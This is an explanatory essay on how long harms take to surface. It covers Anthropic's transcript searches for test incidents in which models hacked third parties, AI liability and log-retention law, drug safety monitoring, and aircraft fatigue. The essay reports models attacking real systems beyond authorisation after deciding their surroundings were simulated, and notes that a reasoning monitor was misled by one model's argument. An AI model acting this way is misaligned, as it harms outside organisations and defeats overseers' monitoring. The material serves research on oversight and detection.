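| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its search and halts its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies the three organisations affected |
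| August | It finds the January incident in transcripts that the first search had missed |
| 9 September | It discloses the January incident and a much wider search |

The first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six (about one in 23,500) had led to the three incidents. The onset lag was almost zero, but the detection lag was about three months for the earliest of the three and more than six for the January incident. The detection lag could have been much longer, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Attribution took almost no extra time because Anthropic had started with the actions and read forward to the harm, so it found both together.

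According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling catches common problems much more reliably than rare ones. If there are six bad runs, a random 1% sample has a 6% chance of including any of them, and even a 10% sample would miss all six more than half the time.

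The July search was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic had used to save time overlooked a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the January incident in them. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* has the order wrong, since Anthropic already knew of all four incidents before this search.

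Finding all four incidents again was a useful but weak check on the wider search. A method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about once in 20 attempts, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The company also tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor. On 31 August, METR reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

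A successful search doesn't help outsiders if the company keeps the result secret. *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters report published by KSL, states that OpenAI did not disclose its agents' hijacking of a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters made it public. Laws can require disclosure, but The Next Web notes that such duties begin only once the company knows about an incident, so they give it no reason to search.

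### What the stored transcripts made possible

Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July, it said that they were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and that the models seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

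Some of the new evidence came from experiments that required detailed transcripts. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point, changed the evidence it saw, and observed what it did next, much as Shen and colleagues did with failed coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 responded little to clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

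A third model had stopped by itself in the original run, which Anthropic had cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism. In most reruns, the model carried on. The original transcript was accurate, but it showed only one of several ways the model could behave.

Even with these tools, Anthropic found no single root cause in the models' training. It identified the runs responsible within a day of starting to look, which was enough to begin securing the test environments. Almost seven weeks later, it still could not fully explain the models' behavior, and a lasting fix to the models may depend on that explanation.

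### Linking an output to a harm

Test transcripts are unusually good evidence because they record both the model's actions and other computers' responses. But when a chatbot gives advice, the consequences usually occur where the company can't see them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood pressure medicine. It says yes, she stops, and two years later she has a stroke.

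An investigator can trace the stroke to the chatbot only if somebody kept the conversation. The investigator also needs to know which version of the model answered and what instructions it had, because the company may have replaced the model several times since. If the company has kept the old version, researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times and see how often it gives the same advice.

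The next step is to connect the advice with the stroke. The company's log contains the chatbot's answer but no record of what the woman did afterwards. Her medical records include the stroke and perhaps an unfilled prescription, but probably nothing about a chatbot. Programmers can use version history to find the commit that last changed a line of code, but no comparable record connects a person's decision with the conversation that prompted it.

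Finally, the investigator has to determine whether the harm would have occurred without the fault, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. The woman might have stopped taking the medicine anyway, or had the stroke while taking it. Researchers can rerun the model, but that won't show what would have happened to her over those two years.

### Proof in one case and evidence across many

A comparison group can partly replace the missing rerun. Suppose 100,000 people received the advice and 300 of them had a stroke within two years, compared with 200 among 100,000 similar people who did not receive it. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. If the groups really are comparable, the advice caused about 100 strokes, but the figures don't identify which ones. For a patient picked at random from the 300, the probability that the advice caused the stroke is

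$$\frac{RR-1}{RR} = \frac{1.5-1}{1.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

where $RR$ is the risk with the advice divided by the risk without it. This is a minimum. If the advice also prevented some strokes, it must have caused more than 100 to leave the same gap.

Civil courts in the United States and England generally ask whether the fault more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, that requires an $RR$ above 2, so all 300 patients would lose their cases even though the company had caused about 100 strokes. With 500 strokes instead of 300, the probability that the fault caused any given patient's stroke would be 60%, and all 500 patients could win, including about 200 who would have had a stroke anyway.

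Evidence about the individual can change these odds. If the woman's pharmacy records show that she stopped collecting her medicine the week after the conversation, and her blood pressure then rose sharply, her case is much stronger than average. The Anthropic incidents are an extreme example, because each transcript was almost enough to prove its case even though six runs in 141,006 would hardly have affected any average.

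Proving individual cases takes a lot of work, however. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that AI makes decisions easy to produce in bulk, but someone may still have to examine each disputed diagnosis or denied benefit individually. A court awarding compensation has to decide whom to pay, whereas a company or regulator that only wants to correct the chatbot can act on the group figures without knowing who the 100 patients are.

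*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes this somewhat easier for claimants. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the company, and if the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. A stroke patient who can show only a one-in-three probability of causation would probably still lose.

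### Sindell and liability by market share

Judith Sindell's evidence had a different gap. Her mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for a tumour she developed years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not establish which one had made her mother's pills. Her claim would have failed under the ordinary rules, which required her to show that a particular company was responsible.

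In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed the plaintiff to sue a group of manufacturers that together accounted for a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. A company with 40% of the market would thus pay $400,000 of a $1 million award. Almost every company would pay the wrong amount in each case, but roughly the right amount over many cases. If 1,000 claimants each won $1 million, the company with 40% of the market would pay $400 million, about as much as if the court had known who made every pill and 40% had come from that company.

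Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that the law had always required a claimant to match her injury to a particular defendant's conduct. The majority answered that otherwise the whole loss would fall on the injured person, the only party certain to be blameless. The majority's argument seems better when many people have similar claims, because errors in what each company pays then largely cancel out, but the dissenters' objection is much stronger for a single claim. In 1988 the same court limited each company's liability to its own market share, so a claimant who sues companies with 70% of the market can recover only 70% of her damages.

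The decision still required plaintiffs to prove that DES had caused their injuries, so it would not help the stroke patient. A court could extend the idea by awarding each of the 300 patients a third of their damages, so that the company would pay for about 100 strokes in total. The EU directive contains no such rule.

Market shares would also be a poor guide to responsibility for AI harms. DES was much the same drug whoever made it, but a company whose chatbot handles 40% of conversations might be responsible for 5% of the dangerous advice, or 80%. An openly available model that dozens of firms run unchanged is closer to DES, although its developer is known. A record of which model gave the answer would make it unnecessary to divide liability by market share, as a record of who made the pills would have in Sindell's case.

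### Logs and legal claims that expire too soon

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep some records of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for the companies that provide them. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and data protection law takes precedence over them.

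These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices follow on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Ordinary chatbots and coding assistants generally fall outside the high-risk category, so the six-month minimum would not cover most of the cases in the earlier sections. Flux Point Studios contrasts that minimum with the ten years for which providers must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation, which describes how the system was built but not what it told a particular person.

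| Rule | Length | Starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a high-risk system's logs | At least 6 months | The system creates the log |
| Time to sue after learning of the harm | 3 years | The injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable |
| Final limit on claims | 10 years | The product reaches the market |
| Final limit for slow-appearing injuries | 25 years | The product reaches the market |

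The three-year period starts roughly when the feedback delay ends, so slow discovery doesn't shorten it. The final limits start before the harm begins, so the onset, detection and attribution lags all count against them.

Suppose an AI system for bowel screening reaches the market in January 2029 and misses a growth in January 2030. The hospital may be free to delete the log that July. If the patient learns in January 2036 that she has cancer and that the system missed it, the three-year period for suing and the ten-year limit both end in January 2039. If she learns this only in January 2040, the ten-year limit has already passed. She can probably rely on the 25-year limit, which ends in January 2054, but the three-year period still applies, so she has to sue by January 2043. In either case, the log may have been deleted more than five years before anyone needs it. The AI Act requires a retention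 period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and six months would be hard to defend for cancer screening, but the Act specifies no minimum longer than six months.

The short log period could also weaken the directive's rules on evidence. A company has to disclose evidence at its disposal, but if it has lawfully deleted the log, it probably has nothing to disclose. A company that expects its logs to be damaging therefore has a reason to delete them on schedule. The claimant could still argue that proof had become excessively difficult, but she would need other evidence that a defect was likely.

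The directive gives several kinds of late harm less protection or none. The 25-year limit applies only to personal injury, which includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Claims for damaged property or lost private data end after ten years. The directive does not cover data used for professional purposes, so a scientist would have no claim under it if an AI agent deleted the data from a long-running experiment. A company can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. This defence could matter more than any deadline for harms that nobody understands until years later, although member states may remove it.

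Updates complicate the ten-year limit because a substantial modification starts a new period. A major change to a model might therefore start a new ten-year period, while a minor correction would not. Determining which changes were substantial, and which version caused the harm, again requires old records.

#### An illness that progressed slowly

The old directive, which still governs products already on the market before 9 December 2026, has the ten-year limit but no exception for injuries that are slow to appear. The EU's Court of Justice considered this limit in a case about a Frenchwoman known as LF. *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) reports that she received a vaccine in March 2003 and reported symptoms from 2004, and that medical examinations in 2008 identified a muscle condition. *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain)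 Future* (Tulibacka, 2025) recounts that she apparently waited seven more years before applying to a compensation scheme, which found no causal link, and another three before suing the manufacturer.

Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the court, had argued that applying the limit unconditionally to progressive injuries violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Liability for Vaccines*, 2025). The judges nevertheless upheld the limit for progressive illnesses in March 2026 (Mason Hayes & Curran, *Application of limitation periods under the PLD*, 2026). The new 25-year limit might not have helped LF either. It applies to people who could not sue within ten years because their injury was latent, and she was diagnosed about five years before her time ran out.

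Tulibacka gives several reasons for having a final time limit on claims. Evidence deteriorates, and companies need to close their books and obtain affordable insurance. Better records would weaken only the first reason. She also notes that the new directive does not define "latency" and that some injuries may take longer than 25 years to appear. Instead of open-ended claims, she suggests letting people with a progressing illness notify the manufacturer early to protect their right to sue. For AI systems, the company could also use such a notice to decide which logs to preserve.

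### How long to keep the records

Anthropic would have lost the January transcript if it had deleted its test records after six months. How much longer a company should keep records depends on how long harms take to surface. Suppose the delay before somebody needs a log averages two years and follows an exponential distribution. The share of cases in which the log still exists is then

$$1-e^{-R/2}$$

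where $R$ is the retention period in years. Six months of retention covers 22% of cases, three years covers 78% and ten years covers 99%. The first extra years are worth the most, unless the harm is one like cancer that rarely appears early.

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle to tracing harm. A chatbot company with 100 million conversations a day, at 10 kilobytes each, would accumulate 3,650 terabytes in ten years. At an assumed price of $10 per terabyte per month, storing that much data would cost $36,500 a month. Searching the transcripts can cost far more. If an AI review cost ten cents per transcript, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic flagged would cost $920,000, and reviewing all 481 million would cost $48 million.

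Privacy is a stronger objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a breach of a ten-year archive would expose about 20 times as many conversations as a breach of a six-month one. Some business customers want the provider to keep nothing at all. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes an Anthropic system for these customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring can detect problems its designers anticipated. But if a new kind of harm comes to light a year later, nobody can go back and check for earlier cases the way Anthropic did in July.

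The privacy objection is much weaker for test records, which need not contain customer conversations. Companies could keep these records for many years, together with the model versions that produced them. They could also keep records of many internal agent runs for that long, after removing passwords and personal details.

For private conversations, a company could delete the text after a few months but keep the date, the model version and a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. A user who saved the conversation could use the fingerprint years later to prove what the chatbot had told them. This protects only people who save their conversations, and it does not let the company search for harms that nobody has reported. To look for those, the company could ask a random group of users for permission to keep their conversations and contact them again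 after a year or two. A large enough sample could reveal a rise in strokes from 200 to 300 per 100,000 people, but it would probably miss an event as rare as the ones Anthropic found.

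## How drug regulators find harms that trials are too short to show

Drug regulators have relied on late follow-up for decades, but contacting chatbot users again after a year or two would be new for most AI companies. Most of the main trials behind approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Such a trial can miss a harm because it has too few patients or ends too soon, and adding patients solves only the first problem.

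### Too few patients or too little time

If a drug harms a share $p$ of the people who take it, the chance that a trial of $n$ patients sees no case is $(1-p)^n$. That chance is 5% when

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{or roughly}\quad p = \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of thumb that misled the hypothetical code reviewer, and statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single complication. After 3,000 patients with no case, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, it could harm 1,000 of them. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) put it another way: even if none of the first $n$ patients has the event, three of the next $n$ quite possibly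 will.

The rule is little help with heart attacks, because people who take no drug also have them. Suppose a drug nearly doubles their rate, from 0.78 to 1.5 per 100 patients a year. If 500 patients take it for six months and 500 take a placebo, you would expect about four heart attacks in the drug group and two in the placebo group, a gap small enough that chance often produces it.

A larger trial can detect rarer harms, but not harms that begin after the trial ends. Exposure to a drug is usually measured in patient-years, which can obscure this limit. Following 3,000 patients for one year or 1,000 patients for three years gives 3,000 patient-years, but only the smaller trial can show what happens in the third year.

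### Rofecoxib and the disputed 18 months

Researchers spent years working out which of these problems had hidden the harm from rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in 1999. It was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, but it lowered the body's production of prostacyclin, which helps prevent blood clots.

A warning came as early as 2000 from a trial called VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a later review, gives the rate of cardiovascular events on rofecoxib as 2.37 times the rate on naproxen. But the trial had no placebo group, and naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, so rofecoxib might have been causing heart attacks or naproxen might have been preventing them. The trial also provided little evidence about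 long-term use, because only 1,045 patients were still under observation at 12 months, according to a chart reproduced by Karha and Topol.

The published data may also have been incomplete. The medical journal CMAJ reported that a Merck memo from July 2000 came to light in a lawsuit five years later. The memo indicated that at least two of the VIGOR article's authors knew four and a half months before publication that 20 participants had had heart attacks.

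The comparison with a placebo came from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the bowel. The trial randomly assigned 2,586 patients to 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day or a placebo for three years (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*). Committees that did not know which treatment each patient had received checked every suspected blood clot, including heart attacks and strokes. The table gives the confirmed cases, with the rate per 100 patient-years in brackets.

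| Period | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, the day the trial stopped, about two months before its planned end.

Bresalier and colleagues concluded that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. The cardiologist Steven Nissen told CBS News (*Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw*) that this supposed delay was a key part of the legal defence in the liability cases. Merck faced more than 11,500 lawsuits at the time.

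The table gives only weak support for a delay. Most of the jump in relative risk came from the placebo group, whose rate fell by two thirds, while the rate on rofecoxib rose modestly. If the placebo rate had stayed at 1.13, the relative risk in the later period would have been about 1.5. The confidence interval for the first 18 months includes a doubling of risk, so the trial could not rule out that rofecoxib was as dangerous at the start as it was later. Heart failure and related conditions affected 17 patients on rofecoxib and four on placebo, and that difference appeared early, at about five months.

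In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the article. The researchers had planned to test whether the relative risk changed with the logarithm of time, but they used time itself. With the planned test, the P value rose from 0.01 to 0.07, which is not statistically significant. The journal deleted the statements about 18 months. The blog post *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) reproduces the correction.

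The original analysis had also left out any event more than 14 days after a patient's last dose. HealthDay's *Journal Corrects Vioxx Article to Reflect Short-Term Heart Risk* reports that when researchers added the later events, the risk seemed to start rising within four to six months, though the numbers were too small to be sure. The cut-off may have hidden harms from the drug, because 32% of the rofecoxib patients stopped treatment early, compared with 25% on placebo, and more of them stopped because of high blood pressure. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) explain that Merck's plan for its Alzheimer's trials avoided this problem by analysing safety by intention to treat, which means counting patients in their original group even after they stop taking the drug.

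CBS News reported that the correction revealed an elevated risk throughout treatment. The statistics do not establish this, because a test can fail to detect a change in risk that did occur. NEJM Clinician (2006) quotes the journal's statistical consultant, who said more cautiously that "one could not conclude from the data" that a shorter course was safe. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included at least a year of follow-up after treatment for most patients. It found 59 cases of heart attack, stroke or certain types of death on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo. The relative risk did not change substantially over time, which is consistent with an early rise.

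If the risk did rise early, a large placebo-controlled trial lasting a year might have settled the question by about 2001, and length was not the earlier trials' main shortcoming. Much of the time between VIGOR and the withdrawal would then count as attribution lag, because people had noticed the heart attacks but could not agree on what caused them.

### DES and a harm in the next generation

No realistic trial would have revealed the worst harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES), the drug in Judith Sindell's market-share liability case. The FDA approved this synthetic oestrogen in 1941 and approved its use to prevent miscarriage in 1947. UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018) estimates that about 4.8 million pregnant women in the United States took it.

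In 1966 doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began to see vaginal cancer in young women. The hospital had never before recorded it in a woman under 50. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES while pregnant and wondered if the drug had anything to do with the cancer.

Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, tested her suspicion with a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who have a disease and look back at what they were exposed to. For each of eight patients, they found four healthy women born at the same hospital within five days of the patient, and asked all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES. None of the 32 other mothers had, according to the paper's abstract, though one had according to UChicago Medicine.

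Bleeding and earlier miscarriages were also more common among the patients' mothers. Doctors prescribed DES for these problems, so the problems, rather than the drug, might have caused the cancer. But their association with the cancer was weaker, and troubled pregnancies had existed long before DES, whereas this cancer had been almost unknown in young women. Within the year, the FDA warned against giving DES to pregnant women. Later studies confirmed the link between DES and the cancer.

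Eight cases were enough to reveal the link to DES because the cancer was rare and distinctive. Following daughters forward from the pregnancies would have been far less efficient. By 2014 a registry had recorded about 700 patients. If all of them were daughters of the 4.8 million American women who took DES, and half of those women's babies were girls, about 1 in 3,400 daughters developed the cancer. That figure is very rough, since the registry may have missed patients and includes some whose mothers never took DES. At that rate, a trial that followed 1,000 exposed daughters for 20 years would have had about a 75% chance of recording no cases.

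Doctors had a good reason to stop prescribing DES much earlier. A randomised trial at the University of Chicago found in 1953 that the drug did nothing to prevent miscarriage, but they went on prescribing it for 18 years. Although nobody in 1953 could have known about the cancer, doctors could have known that their patients were accepting unknown risks for no benefit.

### CAST and the wrong early measurement

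Regulators can shorten a trial by using a surrogate outcome, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous example of the risk. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also save lives.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes an unusually strict test of that hope. Researchers first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs, which suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them. Only these patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the main trial. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The final count in Journal Watch (1991)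 was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients. But the drugs must also have affected survival in some way that the heartbeat count did not capture, which violates the main condition for a valid surrogate. Evaluating a chatbot over a short window during training carries the same risk.

Individual doctors were unlikely to notice the problem. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.5 deaths in ten months instead of 0.6, and heart patients die for many reasons. The treatment would also have appeared to work in patients whose heartbeat became regular.

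The FDA still approves some drugs on surrogate outcomes. Its accelerated approval programme lets drugs for serious diseases reach patients early, and companies must then confirm the benefit in further studies.

### What happens after approval

The Sentinel Initiative's *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel* lists four stages in the FDA's search for harms that trials missed: identifying a signal, evaluating it, refining the evidence and taking action.

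Most signals start with reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers. The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, covering products ranging from vaccines to animal food. In March 2026 it began to merge the databases into one system that publishes reports in real time instead of once a quarter.

Analysts then look for combinations of a drug and a harm that are reported more often than expected. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the ratio of five is a reason to investigate. Analysts can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people take the drug. But neither a high nor a low ratio proves whether the drug is responsible. A news story, for example, can raise the ratio by prompting a wave of reports.

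A single case can also start an investigation. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. After FDA staff found the case in a medical journal, they used Sentinel, a network of databases built mainly from insurance claims, to find out how many children took beta-blockers, for what conditions, and how often low blood sugar followed. The agency then approved new warnings on the labels.

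Sentinel shows how many people took a drug and came to no harm, which voluntary reports do not. By April 2024 it held over 1.3 billion person-years of data, and an analysis often takes months, compared with years for a custom-built study. It also links the records of mothers and infants for 11.8 million births. The Boston doctors had to make this kind of link by interviewing mothers.

The FDA can require the manufacturer to run a study if reports and Sentinel are not enough to answer a safety question, and a clinical trial if an ordinary study would not be enough either. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of 110 new drugs and biologics approved between 2009 and 2012 had at least one such requirement.

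Finally, the agency can change the label, warn doctors, restrict how they prescribe the drug or, rarely, have it taken off the market. It can also loosen restrictions. In 2025, after a review that used Sentinel data, it ended a safety programme that had required regular blood tests for patients taking the schizophrenia drug clozapine.

### How many drugs turn out to have new risks

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32.0%) had at least one significant safety event after approval: a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or a safety communication. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

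Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter of them it was more than six. These times run from approval to official action, so they include any months the agency spent deliberating. They probably understate the true delay, because the newest drugs had been on sale for only about six years and any later events were not counted.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69.2%), after a median of 2.2 years. This is a larger share than Downing and colleagues found, but it includes ordinary additions to the warnings on a label, which they did not count. Without those additions, at most 12 drugs (23%) had safety actions, though the follow-up was shorter than in the earlier study. The two studies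 therefore do not show that drugs have become more dangerous.

More safety actions can also reflect better monitoring. In Mooghali and colleagues' data, 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The analyses may have found harms that would otherwise have stayed hidden, or the FDA may have asked for analyses where it already suspected a safety problem.

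### Where the system fails

Voluntary reports work best for harms like the DES cancers, which are unusual enough that a doctor looks for a cause, and work badly for common illnesses. The relative risk of clots in APPROVe was 1.92, so about half of the clots among rofecoxib users would have happened without the drug. A doctor whose 65-year-old arthritis patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the painkiller, and the resulting under-reporting does not shrink as the database grows.

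Sentinel doesn't depend on anyone suspecting that a drug caused harm, but the insurance claims it uses lack clinical detail and cover only short periods of people's lives. It has 1.3 billion person-years of data for 371 million patient identifiers, an average of 3.5 years each. Some people will have much longer records, but a harm that takes 20 years to appear would be hard to detect in a database like this.

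By the end of 2024, Sentinel's routine scans for unexpected harms had produced only two statistically significant alerts, and the FDA decided that neither needed further evaluation. That could mean that the scanned drugs are as safe as their trials suggested, or that the scans are not very sensitive. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 label changes and one withdrawal. Many of the analyses had other purposes, such as tracking how doctors use a drug, so these figures don't give a success rate.

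Required studies can take years to finish. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* examined 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, companies had confirmed the benefit of 61% and withdrawn 19%, and 20% were unresolved. Some of the unresolved approvals were only two years old, so not all were overdue. But the withdrawn uses had stayed approved for a median of 3.8 years, during which patients took drugs based on evidence that was not later confirmed.

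Follow-up has also become more important because companies now submit less evidence for approval. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin et al., 2026) found that the number of studies supporting each approval has fallen steadily since 2016.

### What the system takes for granted

All this monitoring depends on the product staying the same. A rofecoxib tablet in 2004 was the same drug as in 1999, so researchers could combine five years of data. When a product changes but keeps its name, the combined data can be misleading. For example, some batches of the blood pressure drug valsartan contained cancer-causing impurities, and Sentinel's analysts had to study the use of contaminated valsartan separately. AI companies change their products on purpose and far more often.

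Researchers also need to know who took the drug, how much and when. Pharmacy claims usually record how much of the drug each patient received and when, but not whether they took it. The DES study had to rely on mothers' memories of pregnancies about 20 years earlier, which was possible because a drug taken to save a pregnancy is hard to forget. Few people will remember which chatbot advised them in 2026, and someone whose insurer used AI to assess a claim may never have known that it did.

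The last requirement, which is easy to neglect, is a comparison group. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies that Korean law had required after approval. In one, 40% of patients had an adverse event, but none of the 24 studies had a comparison group, so nobody could tell how many of those patients would have fallen ill without the drug. People who avoid a widely used AI product may soon be too few and too unusual to serve as a comparison group, so a company would do best to assign one at random when it releases the product.

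## How engineers find cracks in aircraft and bridges before they fail

Drug regulators usually discover a hidden harm after it has reached patients, but aircraft engineers try to find damage while it is still a latent fault. Their main concern is fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, even when no single load comes close to breaking it. A crack can start at a rivet hole, a scratch or a flaw in the metal, so engineers cannot rule cracks out. Modern airliners therefore rely on damage tolerance, in which engineers design the structure assuming it contains cracks, and inspectors check it often enough to find them before they become dangerous.

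### From a safe life to damage tolerance

The older method gave each part a safe life and did not require anyone to inspect it for cracks. Engineers loaded a test part until it broke, divided the number of load cycles by a safety factor, and had airlines retire parts of that design after that many cycles. If a test wing lasted 40,000 simulated flights and the factor was four, airlines would replace wings of that design after 10,000 flights.

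The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, showed how wrong a service life estimated from tests could be. In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta with 43 people on board. Investigators blamed severe gusts or the pilot's handling, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. In January 1954 a second Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba. According to This Day in Aviation, the airline BOAC grounded its Comets, and de Havilland's engineers recommended more than 60 modifications although nobody yet knew the cause. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later a third Comet broke up near Naples.

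Researchers put a Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. Their tests suggested that fatigue could break the cabin after about 1,000 pressure cycles, and the aircraft lost near Elba had been through 1,290. De Havilland's test cabin had lasted for more than 15,000, but its engineers had earlier pumped the same cabin to twice the normal pressure. This strengthened the metal around the windows, so the test overstated the life of an ordinary cabin more than tenfold.

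After the Comet losses, US rules let manufacturers choose between a safe-life design and a fail-safe design, in which a second part carries the load if the first one breaks. Neither approach accounted for parts that left the factory with defects. In December 1969, a wing came off an F-111, a US Air Force combat aircraft, after only about 100 hours of flying. Inspectors had missed a manufacturing flaw in a steel fitting that held the wing. John W. Lincoln, an Air Force engineer, attributes the service's adoption of damage tolerance to this loss. Under this approach, its engineers had to assume that a new aircraft already contained flaws.

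*Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) lists the problem of structures that cannot be inspected among the lessons of the F-111 crash. The Air Force addressed this by chilling each F-111 to about −40 °C, which makes steel more brittle, and loading its wings heavily on the ground. A wing with a crack above a certain size would break during the test rather than in flight.

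Fail-safe designs turned out to need inspections too. Lincoln describes the 1973 loss of an F-4 fighter, which convinced the Air Force that a second load path is useful only if someone finds the break in the first before the second fails. In 1977 a Boeing 707 operated by the British airline Dan-Air lost its tailplane near Lusaka. The tailplane's rear spar, one of its main beams, had a fatigue crack, according to slides from the FAA's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011).

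The FAA announced in November 1976, before the crash, that its fatigue requirements might need revision, according to its *Damage-Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure*, although the crash is often given as the reason for the civil rules on damage tolerance. In 1978 the FAA made damage tolerance the standard for new airliner designs and allowed a safe life only where inspection was impractical. The present rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, covers fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage. Engine mountings are among the parts it names.

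### How to calculate an inspection interval

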